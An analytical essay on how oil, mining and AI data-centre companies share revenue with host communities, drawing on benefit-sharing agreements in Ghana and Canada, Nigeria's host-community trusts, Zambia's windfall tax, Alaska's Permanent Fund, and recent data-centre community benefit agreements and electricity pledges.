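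The government received about $5 billion a year from this oil. Yet after about 25 years of booming production, Angola ranked 161st of 173 countries on the UN's Human Development Index. Ferguson argues that such investment "hops" between valuable sites and skips the places in between. The Copperbelt's company towns are his counterexample, but he thought mines were becoming more like oil platforms as their technology improved.

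Companies in such enclaves still pay for protection, but much of the money goes to guards. Guards and walls reduce the chance of a stoppage, as a village fund does, but they don't benefit the village. Ferguson reports that private security had become a routine part of African mining, which companies provided for themselves, like electricity. His most extreme example is Sudan, where companies could obtain oil concessions on "uninhabited" land after paramilitaries had driven the residents away.

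Ferguson gives no figures for what oil companies spent on clinics or schools in Angola, so we can't conclude from his account that they spent nothing. He calls his picture "highly simplified" and asks for closer studies of individual enclaves. The anthropologist Hannah Appel's *The Licit Life of Capitalism* (2019) is one such study, of American oil companies in Equatorial Guinea. She argues that companies have to work to keep offshore oil separate from the country around it, using subcontractors, rotating crews and self-contained compounds. They still depend on the government for the contracts that let them operate.

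Appel's point helps explain why the government gets billions of dollars from oil companies. People on shore can't blockade a platform, but a government can refuse a licence, change the tax terms or expel a company. An oil company therefore needs the government's consent far more than the villagers'. The government then decides whether any of the money reaches the villagers.

Companies make some community investments even where they need few local workers. From 2004 a group of companies led by Marathon Oil, together with the government of Equatorial Guinea, paid for malaria control across the island of Bioko, where Marathon had a gas plant. The programme served far more people than the companies employed. The need for healthy workers can explain part of this, as at Obuasi, especially since foreign staff have little immunity to malaria. The companies also had good reason to please a government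 that controlled their contracts. Neither motive would lead them to pay for something that helped only distant villages, unless the government asked for it.

Much of Nigeria's oil has come from wells and pipelines on land, where local people could reach them. Oil companies there didn't need many local workers either, but they paid for the development projects that Frynas criticised. The contrast with Angola suggests that companies' spending on local people depends on whether those people can reach the equipment, as well as on whether the companies need their labour.

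### What else could explain the differences

Angola had a civil war from 1975 to 2002, and a government at war may buy weapons with money that another government would spend on schools. Norway also gets its oil from the sea and has used the revenue to support generous public services. It would therefore be a mistake to blame Angola's poverty on the small number of oil jobs. Offshore oil makes it easy for companies to ignore local people, but a government can still spend the revenue on them.

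The direction of causation is also uncertain. Ferguson notes that the five African countries that received the most foreign investment in 1994–96 were all in the riskiest category of one international study. Angola came first and Equatorial Guinea third. This pattern could mean that enclaves let companies profit from badly governed countries, or that oil revenue helps bad governments survive. It also reflects where the oil is. Dick Cheney, then head of the oil services company Halliburton, dismissed a question about political instability by saying, "You've got to go where the oil is."

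Geography complicates the Australian evidence in the opposite way. The Pilbara has few inhabitants, so a company can spend a large amount per person at a low total cost. It also has a strong state, working courts and a legal process through which Aboriginal groups can negotiate. We therefore can't infer from generous payments there what the same company would do beside a driverless mine in a crowded, poorly governed district.

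Changes in commodity prices could mislead anyone comparing a mine's community spending before and after automation. Cosbey and colleagues thought that the fall in prices had sped up automation because companies were trying to cut costs. A company may buy driverless trucks and reduce its community budget in the same year, both to save money. If prices then recover, a budget tied to profits will rise again. A researcher would therefore conclude that automation had ended community investment if they looked only at the slump, or that it had done no harm if they looked only at the recovery.

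Local-content laws, which make companies hire or buy within the country, can keep spending high at a mine that would otherwise cut it. But if their quotas are set as a share of the workforce, they protect fewer jobs as automation shrinks it. A rule that a fifth of employees must be local guarantees 400 jobs at a mine with 2,000 workers but only 120 at one with 600. IISD compares setting such quotas during automation to aiming at "a sinking target".

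None of the studies discussed here measures what a mine spent on its neighbours before and after it automated. *Mining a Mirage* models wages and purchases, Younga and colleagues count jobs, and Ferguson compares places that differed in many other ways. The American fund is the closest example because payments continued through a huge loss of jobs, but they were made under a contract between companies and a union and were not voluntary spending on a community. The evidence that consent can sustain community investment without local jobs is therefore indirect.

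Companies in the Pilbara have automated some mines years before others, so a researcher could run a better test by comparing two mines with the same owner, mineral and state law, one of which switched to driverless trucks earlier. The researcher would need each mine's community budget for several years before and after the switch, with contractual payments listed separately, as well as the number of workers who lived nearby and any stoppages or threats of legal action. If the budget fell at the mine that automated first and stayed level at the other, that would support the labour explanation. If both budgets stayed level until a dispute over land or water, the need for local consent would be the more likely cause.

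## Shares fixed by contract or by law

A contract or statute makes it harder for a company to stop paying its neighbours, because a court or regulator can order it to continue. The payments may then outlast the reason for them, as the American coal royalty did for some years after machines replaced most of the miners.

How much people receive depends on their bargaining power when they signed and on the formula they accepted. A formula that looks generous in an ordinary year can pay almost nothing extra in a boom.

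### How people negotiate an agreement

Talks on a benefit-sharing agreement usually begin before construction, when the company still needs a permit or wants to avoid a fight over one. The two sides first have to settle who speaks for the community. *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Adebayo 2020), a Simon Fraser University thesis, examines two agreements in a chapter co-written with Adebayo's supervisor, Eric Werker. One covers the Ahafo gold mine in Ghana, which the American company Newmont runs near ten towns. Newmont opened talks with the towns' chiefs in 2005. In 2008 the agreement was signed by a forum of 20 representatives of the chiefs, 18 from community groups, eight from local and regional government, three from Newmont and two from charities.

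The towns bargained from a weak position. Ghanaian landowners can't veto a mine. Newmont paid for one lawyer to help all ten towns, and people told researchers that this lawyer met individually only with the chiefs and mostly translated. Newmont also didn't publish its study of the mine's expected costs and profits, as Canadian mining companies have to, and Adebayo and Werker couldn't get it even by writing to the company. Without knowing what the mine would earn, a town couldn't judge whether an offer was fair.

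Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist who has worked with Aboriginal communities for decades, has tried to reduce this disadvantage. His *Negotiating Major Project Agreements* (1999) sets out a staged process for groups in Cape York, in northern Queensland. Much of the work comes before bargaining, when the community has to agree on what it wants, find money for its own advisers and obtain the company's commercial figures.

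Payments under these agreements include cash on signing or when the project wins approval, yearly rent for land, and royalties based on the volume or value of what the company extracts, or on its profit (O'Faircheallaigh 2011). Most agreements also cover jobs and contracts for local people, and many have terms on pollution and sacred sites. Some restrict the community's right to object, as Rio Tinto's did before the company blasted Juukan Gorge.

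O'Faircheallaigh (2002) pointed out in *Implementation* that signing an agreement doesn't guarantee any of this. Someone has to notice when the company falls short and be able to do something about it. The other agreement in Adebayo's thesis covers Mary River, an iron mine on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The company, Baffinland, and the Qikiqtani Inuit Association appoint equal numbers of members to the two committees that run the agreement. When the association thought Baffinland was breaking its promises, it went to arbitration and won $7.3 million. When Newmont missed its target for local jobs at Ahafo, the two sides lowered the target.

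The text of both agreements is public. Most such agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a company has kept its word, and the next community to negotiate can't find out what the last one got.

### Legal rights and political organisation

Agreements vary widely, even between similar mines. O'Faircheallaigh (2021), in *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada*, reports that some Indigenous groups gain large economic benefits, a significant role in managing the environment and extra protection for their heritage. Others gain little, and some of these also give up legal rights to object. O'Faircheallaigh's earlier study of Australian agreements found that those with strong terms on heritage tended to have strong terms on the environment too, so communities don't seem to be trading one benefit for another.

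The law is an obvious explanation. Under Australia's Native Title Act of 1993, many groups have a right to negotiate over a new mine but no veto. If the two sides haven't agreed after six months, either can ask a tribunal to decide. The tribunal can let the mine go ahead, but it can't award the group a share of profits or sales. A group that holds out for a better offer therefore risks getting no royalty. In Nunavut, where Mary River is, a land claims agreement requires a company to reach a deal with the Inuit organisation before starting a major project on Inuit land, so the company has more to lose from a long delay.

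O'Faircheallaigh argues, however, that political mobilisation, roughly a group's ability to unite behind its demands and press them on the company and the government, explains the outcomes better than differences in the law do. His book, *Negotiations in the Indigenous World*, compares 45 negotiations across Australia's main mining regions. When groups with the same legal rights get very different deals, something other than the law must explain the difference.

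Legal rights still matter. Everyone in the comparison lives in a rich democracy with working courts, and most have some right to negotiate or at least to a hearing. The law may explain little of the difference between two Queensland agreements but much of the difference between Nunavut and rural Ghana. Organising also achieves more when the organisers can threaten to sue.

Adebayo cites a study by Sinziana Dorobantu and Kate Odziemkowska of how share prices reacted when companies signed agreements with communities in Canada. Shareholders valued an agreement more when the community had strong property rights, experience with legal processes and a history of protest. These are the communities best able to stop a mine, so the finding supports the view that companies sign agreements to secure consent.

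### What two agreements were worth

Adebayo and Werker estimated what each agreement would bring the community over the life of the mine, using information available when the parties signed. They counted only the gain from the agreement. For example, if local people would have had a quarter of the jobs anyway, only jobs beyond that quarter counted. They wanted to compare the gain with the mine's rent but lacked good enough figures, so they compared it with the mine's revenue.

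| | Ahafo, Ghana (US$) | Mary River, Canada (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 42m | 122m |
| Royalties and other payments | 34m | 268m |
| Contracts for local firms | not in the agreement | 32m |
| Total | 76m | 422m |
| Share of the mine's revenue | 1.08% | 2.10% |
| Total per person | about 1,500 | about 28,000 |
| Original target for local or Inuit jobs | 35%, rising to 50% | 25% |
| What happened | target cut to 24% in 2014 | 13% by 2017 |

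More than half of Ahafo's $76 million was to come from jobs. The estimate assumed that local people would have had 25% of the jobs without any agreement, slightly more than the 24% that became the target in 2014. If that assumption was right, the promise of jobs had brought the towns nothing by then, and the agreement was worth only its payments, or about 0.5% of revenue. Young people demonstrated against Newmont in 2017 over jobs, contracts and environmental damage.

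Mary River did somewhat better. Adebayo and Werker assumed that Inuit workers would have had about 8% of the jobs anyway, so 13% was a real gain, though only about a quarter of what the agreement had promised. Royalties must also have been far below the estimate, because the price of iron ore fell by more than half in the two years after the signing, and Baffinland dropped its plan to mine 18 million tonnes a year and was mining 3.2 million in 2016.

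The Ahafo towns are close to the mine and live with its effects, while the nearest settlement to Mary River is at least 100 kilometres away. If companies paid according to the harm they did, Ahafo would have received the larger share. Adebayo suggests that property rights matter more than impact, and that the payments may be what a company has to give up to stop a community from fighting the mine. Two agreements can't establish that, but it's what we would expect if the consent explanation were right.

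### Newmont's formula at Ahafo

The payments at Ahafo go to the Newmont Ahafo Development Foundation. Newmont's *Africa* gives the formula as one dollar for every ounce of gold sold plus 1% of the mine's net profit. The per-ounce payment is easy to check and arrives even in a bad year, and the other payment rises with the mine's profit.

MyJoyOnline reported that Newmont paid about $12 million in the foundation's first five years, and that a tenth of it went into an endowment for use after the mine closes. By 2016 the total was $23 million, or roughly $50 a year for each person in the ten towns. Adebayo and Werker's model had predicted $24 million, but the match was partly luck. Gold sold for over $200 an ounce more than they had forecast, but higher mining costs than forecast offset much of the extra revenue.

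MyJoyOnline reported that Newmont had contributed over 136 million cedis to its foundation by December 2022, and that the foundation had spent over 76 million of it on projects. Ghana also requires a tenth of mining royalties to go to the affected communities, whatever their agreements provide. MyJoyOnline put Newmont's royalties for 2025 at 1.628 billion cedis, so the communities' tenth would be about 163 million for that year alone, more than Newmont's total contributions to the foundation by December 2022. Inflation exaggerates the gap, and the royalties came from more than one mine, but the comparison suggests that people near Ahafo have at least as much at stake in how the government handles royalties as in Newmont's foundation.

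The formula was still in force in November 2026, when the mine's general manager, Alex Kofi Annin, spoke at Newmont's twentieth anniversary in Ghana. According to his figures, reported in Ghana MMA's *Newmont invests over $6bn in Ghana, contributes more than $3bn in taxes* (2026), the foundation had awarded more than 15,000 scholarships and helped to build schools, water systems and a nursing college. The people of one town, Kenyasi No. 2, had put more than 13.9 million cedis of their allocation towards a university campus, which has admitted its first 200 students.

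Annin said that the communities decide how to invest the money, but they nominate only four of the foundation's nine trustees. Newmont nominates four others and recommends the chair.

Newmont has also had trouble meeting job targets outside Ghana. In 2024, it met its target for local or Indigenous employment at seven of the 15 sites that had one. It did meet its worldwide target for buying from local and Indigenous suppliers, spending $1.52 billion against a goal of $1.36 billion. Job targets may be harder to meet because it can take years to train a mechanic, while a company can place an order with a local supplier in a week.

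### Nigeria's compulsory trusts

Nigeria has made a similar payment compulsory. Its Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 requires each oil company to set up a trust for the communities around its operations and to pay in 3% of the previous year's operating spending. PwC's *The Petroleum Industry Act and the attempt at addressing host community restiveness* notes that some international companies already funded projects through voluntary agreements with nearby communities. The act made this practice standard and extended it to companies that had never adopted it.

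The act also addresses the company's need for consent. If sabotage or unrest in a community damages oil equipment or disrupts production, the community forfeits part of its money to cover the repairs. People who had nothing to do with the damage lose money too, which gives them a reason to restrain their neighbours.

Adigun (2025), in *NUPRC host community trusts receive N97b, $149m development fund across settlors*, reported that about 102 trusts had received 97 billion naira and $149 million by May 2025. By October the regulator, NUPRC (2025), put the totals at 125 billion naira and $168.9 million, together worth about $250 million, with at least 536 projects under way. The following July, Arise News' *NUPRC* reported over 1,100 projects in progress and more than 200 that the trusts had finished and opened. These counts don't show how many of the finished projects are in use.

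Compliance has been slow and uneven. In mid-2025, Arise News reported that 145 trusts existed and that 94 companies were paying in full. One company can have several trusts, so these figures don't mean that 51 companies failed to pay, but some were evidently behind. *Four years after PIA deadline, OML 13 operator unveils host communities' needs* (Simon, 2026) describes an operator that did not present its study of local people's needs, which is required before any spending, until July 2026.

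The number of trusts had reached 172 by August 2026, according to *NUPRC registers 172 trusts, moves to end host community crisis* (Nnamani, 2026). Some were in court over who should sit on their boards. Such disputes are not surprising, because the company sets up the trust and chooses the trustees, subject to the regulator's approval. The regulator's chief executive, Oritsemeyiwa Eyesan, credited the trusts with bringing peace to volatile areas and helping raise oil production. She may be right, but she offered no comparison with areas that lacked trusts, and better protection of pipelines could have had the same effect.

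Oil companies must by law also pay an older body, the Niger Delta Development Commission. In July 2026 a Senate committee began investigating claims that they had failed to pay it $71.65 million and 30.7 billion naira (Ogundapo, 2026, *Senate panel probes alleged $71.65m, N30.7bn unpaid oil firms' contributions to NDDC*). Oil-producing states also receive at least 13% of the revenue from their oil. A regional forum wants 50%, to pay for environmental damage, health hazards and development (Ogundapo, 2026, *PANDEF demands 50% derivation allocation for oil-producing states*). A legal entitlement evidently doesn't end the bargaining, because people still argue about the rate and who has paid.

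### What each formula pays

The choice of formula matters most when prices or costs change. Suppose a mine sells 400,000 ounces of gold a year and spends $1,200 on each. The price doubles from $1,800 to $3,600, and then automation cuts the cost by 30%, to $840. The table compares the two parts of Newmont's formula with Nigeria's rate and a royalty on sales at Mary River's rate of 1.19%. It leaves out the one-year delay in the Nigerian rule.

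| Yearly payment, US$ million | Price $1,800, cost $1,200 | Price $3,600, cost $1,200 | Price $3,600, cost $840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 an ounce | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3% of operating cost | 14.4 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| 1% of profit | 2.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| 1.19% of sales | 8.6 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| *The mine's profit* | *240* | *960* | *1,104* |

At first the cost-based payment is worth six times as much as the share of profit. It doesn't rise in the boom, and automation then reduces it, so by the end the share of profit pays more. The cost-based payment falls from 6% of the mine's profit to 0.9%.

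A payment based on a mine's costs is poorly suited to automation because it falls when the mine spends less on wages. When the mine replaces local workers, the community loses their pay and $4.3 million from its fund. A payment based on profit rises with automation, but only slightly. Automation saves the mine $144 million a year, some of which used to be local wages, and the community's 1% share of that is $1.4 million.

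A community can negotiate the rate as well as the base. At 6% of profit, it would start with the same $14.4 million as under the cost-based formula, then receive $57.6 million in the boom and $66.2 million after automation. A company might well agree to 6% when it expects ordinary prices, since the two formulas would then cost it the same.

But a share of profit is risky. If the gold price fell to $1,200, the mine would make no profit and the community would get nothing, while 3% of costs would still bring in $14.4 million. The company can also influence profit more easily than the other figures, by selling gold cheaply to its own trading arm abroad or by borrowing from its parent company and deducting the interest. The number of ounces sold and the price of gold are easier to check, which is an argument for a royalty on sales. That royalty doubles in the boom and is unaffected by automation.

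### Taxing a boom

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. A flat royalty gives them only a small share of the gains from a boom, so they may want a charge that rises faster than the price. They can set a rising scale in law in advance or add a windfall tax once profits or prices are unusually high.

In 2016 Zambia adopted a copper royalty that rose with the price. The rate was 4% below $4,500 a tonne, 5% between $4,500 and $6,000, and 6% from $6,000 up. Each rate applied to the whole price, so if copper went from $5,999 to $6,000, the royalty jumped from about $300 to $360 a tonne and the company was worse off. In 2023 the government fixed this by applying each rate only to the part of the price within its band, as most countries do with income tax.

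A company can plan for a scale like this before it decides whether to build. A windfall tax usually comes as a surprise, so it works well for capturing profits nobody foresaw but hurts the government's reputation with investors. If the tax depends on the price alone, it can also hit companies whose costs have risen along with the price, as happened in the gold boom.

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why governments so often raise charges after promising not to. Before a company invests, the government needs its money and expertise, so it offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, and the old terms look too generous. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It is the same hold-up problem, except that the government makes the demands instead of the neighbours.

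Adebayo and Werker found a pattern that may reflect this when they matched 275 gold mining projects with published payments to governments from 2015 to 2017. Riskier countries took a larger share of a mine's net revenue, and the poorest countries took the largest share on average. Standard investment theory predicts that riskier countries have to accept a smaller share, because companies want compensation for the risk. But the theory describes the bargain before a company builds, and these mines already existed. The mines in poorer countries may also have better ore, as Adebayo acknowledges, which would let governments take more without driving companies away.

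### Zambia's windfall tax

Companies know that their bargains may not last, so they ask for protection in writing. When Zambia sold its copper mines, the buyers got contracts that fixed their taxes for 15 to 20 years. Fraser and Lungu point out that at some mines the ore would be gone by the time the government could change the terms.

In the copper boom that followed, the value of Zambia's copper exports more than doubled between 2005 and 2006, to $2.78 billion. In the 2006 election the Patriotic Front, which promised higher taxes on companies, won every urban seat on the Copperbelt, although it lost nationally. The finance minister, Ng'andu Magande, said that with prices so high "the country needs to benefit as well".

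In 2008 the government overrode the contracts by raising the royalty from 0.6% to 3% and the tax on mining profits from 25% to 30%, and by adding a windfall tax on the price of copper. The windfall tax took 25% of the part of the price between $2.50 and $3.00 a pound, 50% of the next 50 cents, and 75% of anything above $3.50. At $4.00 a pound, close to that summer's peak, the tax came to 75 cents a pound. The companies argued that the state was breaking its contracts and that a tax on price was charged regardless of their costs.

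The tax lasted a year. The price of copper fell by about two-thirds between July and December 2008, one Copperbelt mine suspended work, and others cut jobs. President Levy Mwanawasa, who had introduced the tax, died in August. His successor, Rupiah Banda, abolished it in the 2009 budget but kept a separate tax that rose with a company's profits.

Copper was well below $2.50 a pound at the start of 2009, so abolishing the tax saved the companies nothing at first. The concession mattered only once prices recovered. Copper was above $3.00 by the end of the year and passed $4.50 in early 2011, when the old scale would have taken more than a dollar a pound. The Patriotic Front won power later that year and doubled the royalty to 6%, but it didn't restore the windfall tax.

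Vernon's argument is better at explaining why the government could impose the tax than why it gave up. Sunk capital ties a company to a mine only while sales cover the running costs. When they don't, the company loses little by closing the mine, so its threat to leave becomes believable again. A government that also wants new mines has to consider investors who haven't yet committed any capital.

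Ghana can now seek better terms without breaking a contract, because Gold Fields' lease on the large Tarkwa mine is due for renewal in April 2027. Mann (2026), in *Gold Fields Says Tarkwa Paid Ghana US$3.3bn*, reports that local chiefs want the government to refuse the renewal, while the company stresses how much it has paid the state.

Communities gain from a company's sunk capital only if they can also withhold something. The Ahafo towns had no veto, and the agreement they renegotiated six years after signing set a lower job target. The Inuit association renegotiated in 2018, when Baffinland was proposing to expand the mine to 6 million tonnes a year. This time Baffinland promised to spend set amounts on training and recruiting Inuit workers, which it could do however many people applied.

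### Alaska's fund and dividend

Alaska shares oil money even with residents who live hundreds of miles from a well. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's investment earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024.

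The dividend never had the same protection as the fund. Its formula was in an ordinary statute, and for more than thirty years the legislature followed it. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending and that the governor can veto it.

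Politicians have fought over the size of the dividend ever since. It was $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so the fund's earnings also help pay for schools, police and roads, and a larger dividend leaves less for them. Almost every voter receives the dividend and notices when it shrinks. Even so, a formula no longer sets its size, while payments into the fund, which politicians can't stop without voters' approval, have continued since the 1970s. Zambia's windfall tax had no such protection, and hardly anyone received money directly from it.

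Some people want to copy Alaska's fund for AI. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues that AI companies extract human knowledge much as oil companies extract oil, and that the United States should tax them and invest the proceeds for future generations. He compares his proposal to a severance tax, a charge on each barrel that comes out of the ground, which he takes to be the source of Alaska's fund. But the state's constitution dedicates to the fund royalties and lease payments, which the state collects because it owns the oil. This weakens the analogy, since no government owns human knowledge the way Alaska owns its oil.

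Leahey would charge companies for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. He suggests millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. But at a millionth of a penny, a model with a trillion parameters would owe only $10,000. Raising $10 million from it would take a thousandth of a penny per parameter. The tax would also have the same weakness as Newmont's payment of a dollar an ounce, because a developer whose profits rose tenfold would owe no more than before. It could owe less if it learned to do the same work with a smaller model.

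## What AI developers pay the places that host their data centres

Leahey's tax is only a proposal, but the AI industry already pays towns that host its data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Like a driverless mine, a data centre takes a huge amount of capital, needs land, electricity, water and local permits, and employs hardly anyone once it is running.

The campus planned for Warrenton, Missouri, a city of about 8,400 people, is an extreme example. The company must create at least 70 jobs with average pay of $100,000 or more, and the city is to issue $85 billion in bonds for the project, according to *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group. That is about $1.2 billion for each guaranteed job. The true figure may be lower, because 70 is a minimum and the company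 may install less equipment than the bonds allow for. A smaller project in Marysville, Ohio, is estimated to create about 50 permanent jobs for $1 billion of investment, or $20 million a job.

Building a data centre takes far more workers than running one. In the summer of 2026, about 2,600 workers were building a data centre in Ellendale, North Dakota, which has 1,100 residents. A project in St. Louis is expected to create 1,050 construction jobs and about 200 permanent ones.

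The need to attract workers can't explain much of the spending at this scale. If each of Warrenton's 70 workers accepted $2,000 a year less to live in a pleasant town, as in the earlier clinic example, the company would save $140,000 a year in wages. But it has promised local services about $79 million, mostly over 15 years, or roughly $5 million a year. Ellendale is a partial exception, because up to 600 people may move there and the company behind the project is helping to finance new housing, much as mining companies once did.

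### Who is paying

The word "developer" can mean a company that makes AI models or one that buys land, obtains permits and puts up buildings. Companies of the second kind, called builders below, often lease the finished data centre to an AI developer or a cloud computing company. Much of the money attributed to "AI companies" comes from builders.

Hoplamazian (2026) collected examples of both in *Want an animal shelter?*, an article for the news outlet NOTUS. OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and their partners gave $10 million towards a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion campus for OpenAI. The centre's plans include a waterfall and a lazy river. Google offered a volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, $250,000, more than the department's annual budget. Teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, got $50,000 bonuses that Hoplamazian attributes to Meta, although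 the money may have reached them through local taxes.

Data centre builders have paid or offered at least as much as the AI developers themselves. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. NorthPoint Development proposed giving $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data centre there for Amazon, and some residents called the offer a bribe.

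A data centre's builder probably recovers some of these payments through the rent it charges, so an AI developer that rents the site may help fund a local project, such as an animal shelter, without knowing it. But the builder decides what to offer, so its offers are weak evidence of what an AI developer would do with its own profits.

The gifts are also small compared with the cost of the projects. The $10 million for Saline is about 0.02% of the campus's $43 billion cost. If investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, as in the earlier mining example, the finished campus would cost them about $83 million for every week it stood idle, so the gift would pay for itself if it prevented a single day's delay.

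### Taxes paid and taxes forgiven

Taxes can bring a town far more money than gifts do. Ellendale's mayor, Don Flaherty, expects the town's tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. News From The States reports that taxes from about 30 data centres have paid for several public buildings in Quincy, Washington, which used to be a poor farming town. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 70 data centres and has cut residential property taxes every year for a decade.

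Many places give up much of this revenue to attract a project. At least ten states lose more than $100 million a year by exempting data centres from sales taxes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order*. In Texas, the projected cost is nearly $3.3 billion, according to the campaign group Good Jobs First, cited in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. That is about 220 times the cost of the animal shelter in Ellis County.

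A community benefits agreement often combines promises of payment with tax relief. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) defines it as a binding contract in which a company provides benefits and the community agrees to support the project or at least not oppose it. Few contracts that serve this purpose are called community benefits agreements. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten such contracts, including these six.

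| Place | Promised to the community | Tax relief for the company | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20m, plus $250,000 for planning | none in the agreement | 150 expected |
| St. Louis, Missouri | almost $16m | none | about 200 expected |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18m over the project's life | about $529m over 20 years | at least 15 in each phase |
| Festus, Missouri | $40m over ten years, plus $5m for a fire station | 75% to 100% of the tax on equipment for 25 years | no figure |
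| Warrenton, Missouri | about $79m, mostly over 15 years | 75% of most taxes on equipment for 15 to 20 years | at least 70 |
| El Paso, Texas | no community fund | about $110m for the first phase, up to $550m in all | 50 |

The review describes its ten agreements as "executed" (signed), but its closing summary counts eight. Eight seems more accurate, because one of the ten was a draft that Frederick County, Maryland, never signed, and the St. Louis terms were not yet final.

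Cedar Rapids expects to give the company back about $29 for every dollar the company puts into the community fund. Whether that is a bad deal depends on what the company would have done without the rebate. If it would have built there anyway, the city gives up $529 million and receives $18 million. If it would have built elsewhere, the city gains the fund and the taxes it still collects, which could come to about $470 million. The city can't know which is true, and the company has an incentive to say it would have gone elsewhere.

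In Festus, the company owes the community payments only if it receives the tax relief. The payments are hard to call generous because they return part of a tax the company would otherwise have owed. The agreements in Lancaster and St. Louis come closer to community investment because they include no tax breaks.

### Enforcement and secrecy

Money is the most common subject of these contracts. Eight of the ten include payments and nine deal with taxes, while only six cover water and five cover noise. The financial terms are also more carefully drafted. Lancaster's $20 million is backed by a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. But Lancaster set no decibel limit on noise and can complain about it only once every two years.

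Some of the other promises are very weak. In Pima County, Arizona, the payments are projections that the company can change at its discretion, and the county can't ask a court to make the company perform. In Marysville, the company can sell the project without the city's approval and is free of its obligations once it has given notice. Lancaster's agreement deals with this risk by requiring the seller to transfer its obligations to the buyer before it transfers the land.

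The review concludes that none of the agreements contained binding requirements on jobs, but its own summaries contradict this. El Paso can reduce the company's tax rebate if the company employs fewer than 50 people, Warrenton can raise the payments it collects in place of taxes, and the St. Louis terms include fixed damages. The requirements are easy to meet because they call for so few jobs.

Nobody knows how well these contracts would work if a data centre closed. Several people interviewed for the review had never heard of one shutting down. A sale or a bankruptcy is still possible, and Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, told Hoplamazian that either could leave a town without money it was counting on.

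Secrecy makes it harder for towns to bargain. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes private talks under non-disclosure agreements. The researchers could get some contracts only through public records requests. In DeKalb, Illinois, the city must let the company review such requests and propose redactions, and the company covers the city's costs if anyone sues. Officials negotiating for the first time often had to call other towns to learn what was normal. The ten towns near the Ahafo gold mine had a similar problem.

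Hiding a project may also create the opposition the company fears. *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026), from LCSSP, a science-policy centre at Caltech, links secrecy to protests, tighter local rules and cancelled projects. Residents objected to the noise and water use, and also to learning about important decisions after the work was well under way.

### The $110 million offer in Maryland

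The largest payment to a community in the review was one that the community turned down. Catellus, a builder, wanted to put a data centre campus on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Frederick County, Maryland. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) lists what it offered:

- $40 million for a community centre and recreational space
- $30 million to renovate an elementary school
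- $14.5 million for job training
- $10.5 million to preserve farmland
- $10 million for landscaping and trails
- $5 million for a solar project to lower local energy bills
- $1 million for a fire engine

Catellus would also have built about 20% less, used 80% less drinking water and set aside 433 acres as a nature reserve. It promised to support a state law that would let the county tax data-centre equipment.

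In return, the county would have kept its zoning rules for the site unchanged for eight years, and perhaps another five. If it broke the agreement, it might have had to return money and pay penalties. Catellus already had this protection for part of the land and wanted it for the rest. Critics told the Baltimore Sun that the deal would restrict future county leaders, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026), and that restriction was presumably much of the deal's value to Catellus.

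More than 21,000 residents of Frederick County, Maryland, had signed a petition against a 2,600-acre zone for data centres. The county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, froze data centre development at the start of July 2026, a day after the state's highest court blocked a referendum on the zone (Baltimore Fishbowl, *Frederick County will limit new data center development*). Catellus submitted its offer on 1 September. Fitzwater, who was running for re-election, rejected it on 14 September after hearing residents' concerns. She also extended the freeze to July 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*).

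The petition and the freeze may have made the offer larger, but the county had already wanted such a deal for some time. A working group recommended community benefits in 2024, and in February 2026 the county asked residents what they wanted. It suspended talks in March because of a lawsuit.

### Pledges on electricity bills

In early 2026 several AI developers made promises to all the places that host their data centres. A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills if the utility builds power stations and lines for it and spreads the cost over all its customers, or if the extra demand pushes up the market price of power. If a utility spends $600 million to serve one campus and divides the cost equally among a million households, each pays $600 for equipment it doesn't need.

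Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills. It also said it would put back more water than it used, train local people and stop asking local governments to lower its property taxes. The promise on property taxes casts doubt on the claim that data centre projects depend on such tax breaks, at least when the company is as rich as Microsoft.

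OpenAI made a similar promise about electricity later that month, with a separate plan for each site in its Stargate building programme. In February, Anthropic said it would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, help bring new power supplies online, and cover price increases caused by its demand. These commitments applied to centres built for Anthropic. For capacity it leased in existing buildings, it promised only to look for ways to address the effect on prices. In March, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need.

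These promises could be worth more to residents than a recreation centre. *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (Garofalo, 2025) cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale electricity prices had risen by 267% in five years in areas near data centres. But a company that pays for its own power lines is covering a business cost, as a mine does when it repairs a road its trucks damaged. This protects residents from a loss but doesn't give them a share of the company's gains.

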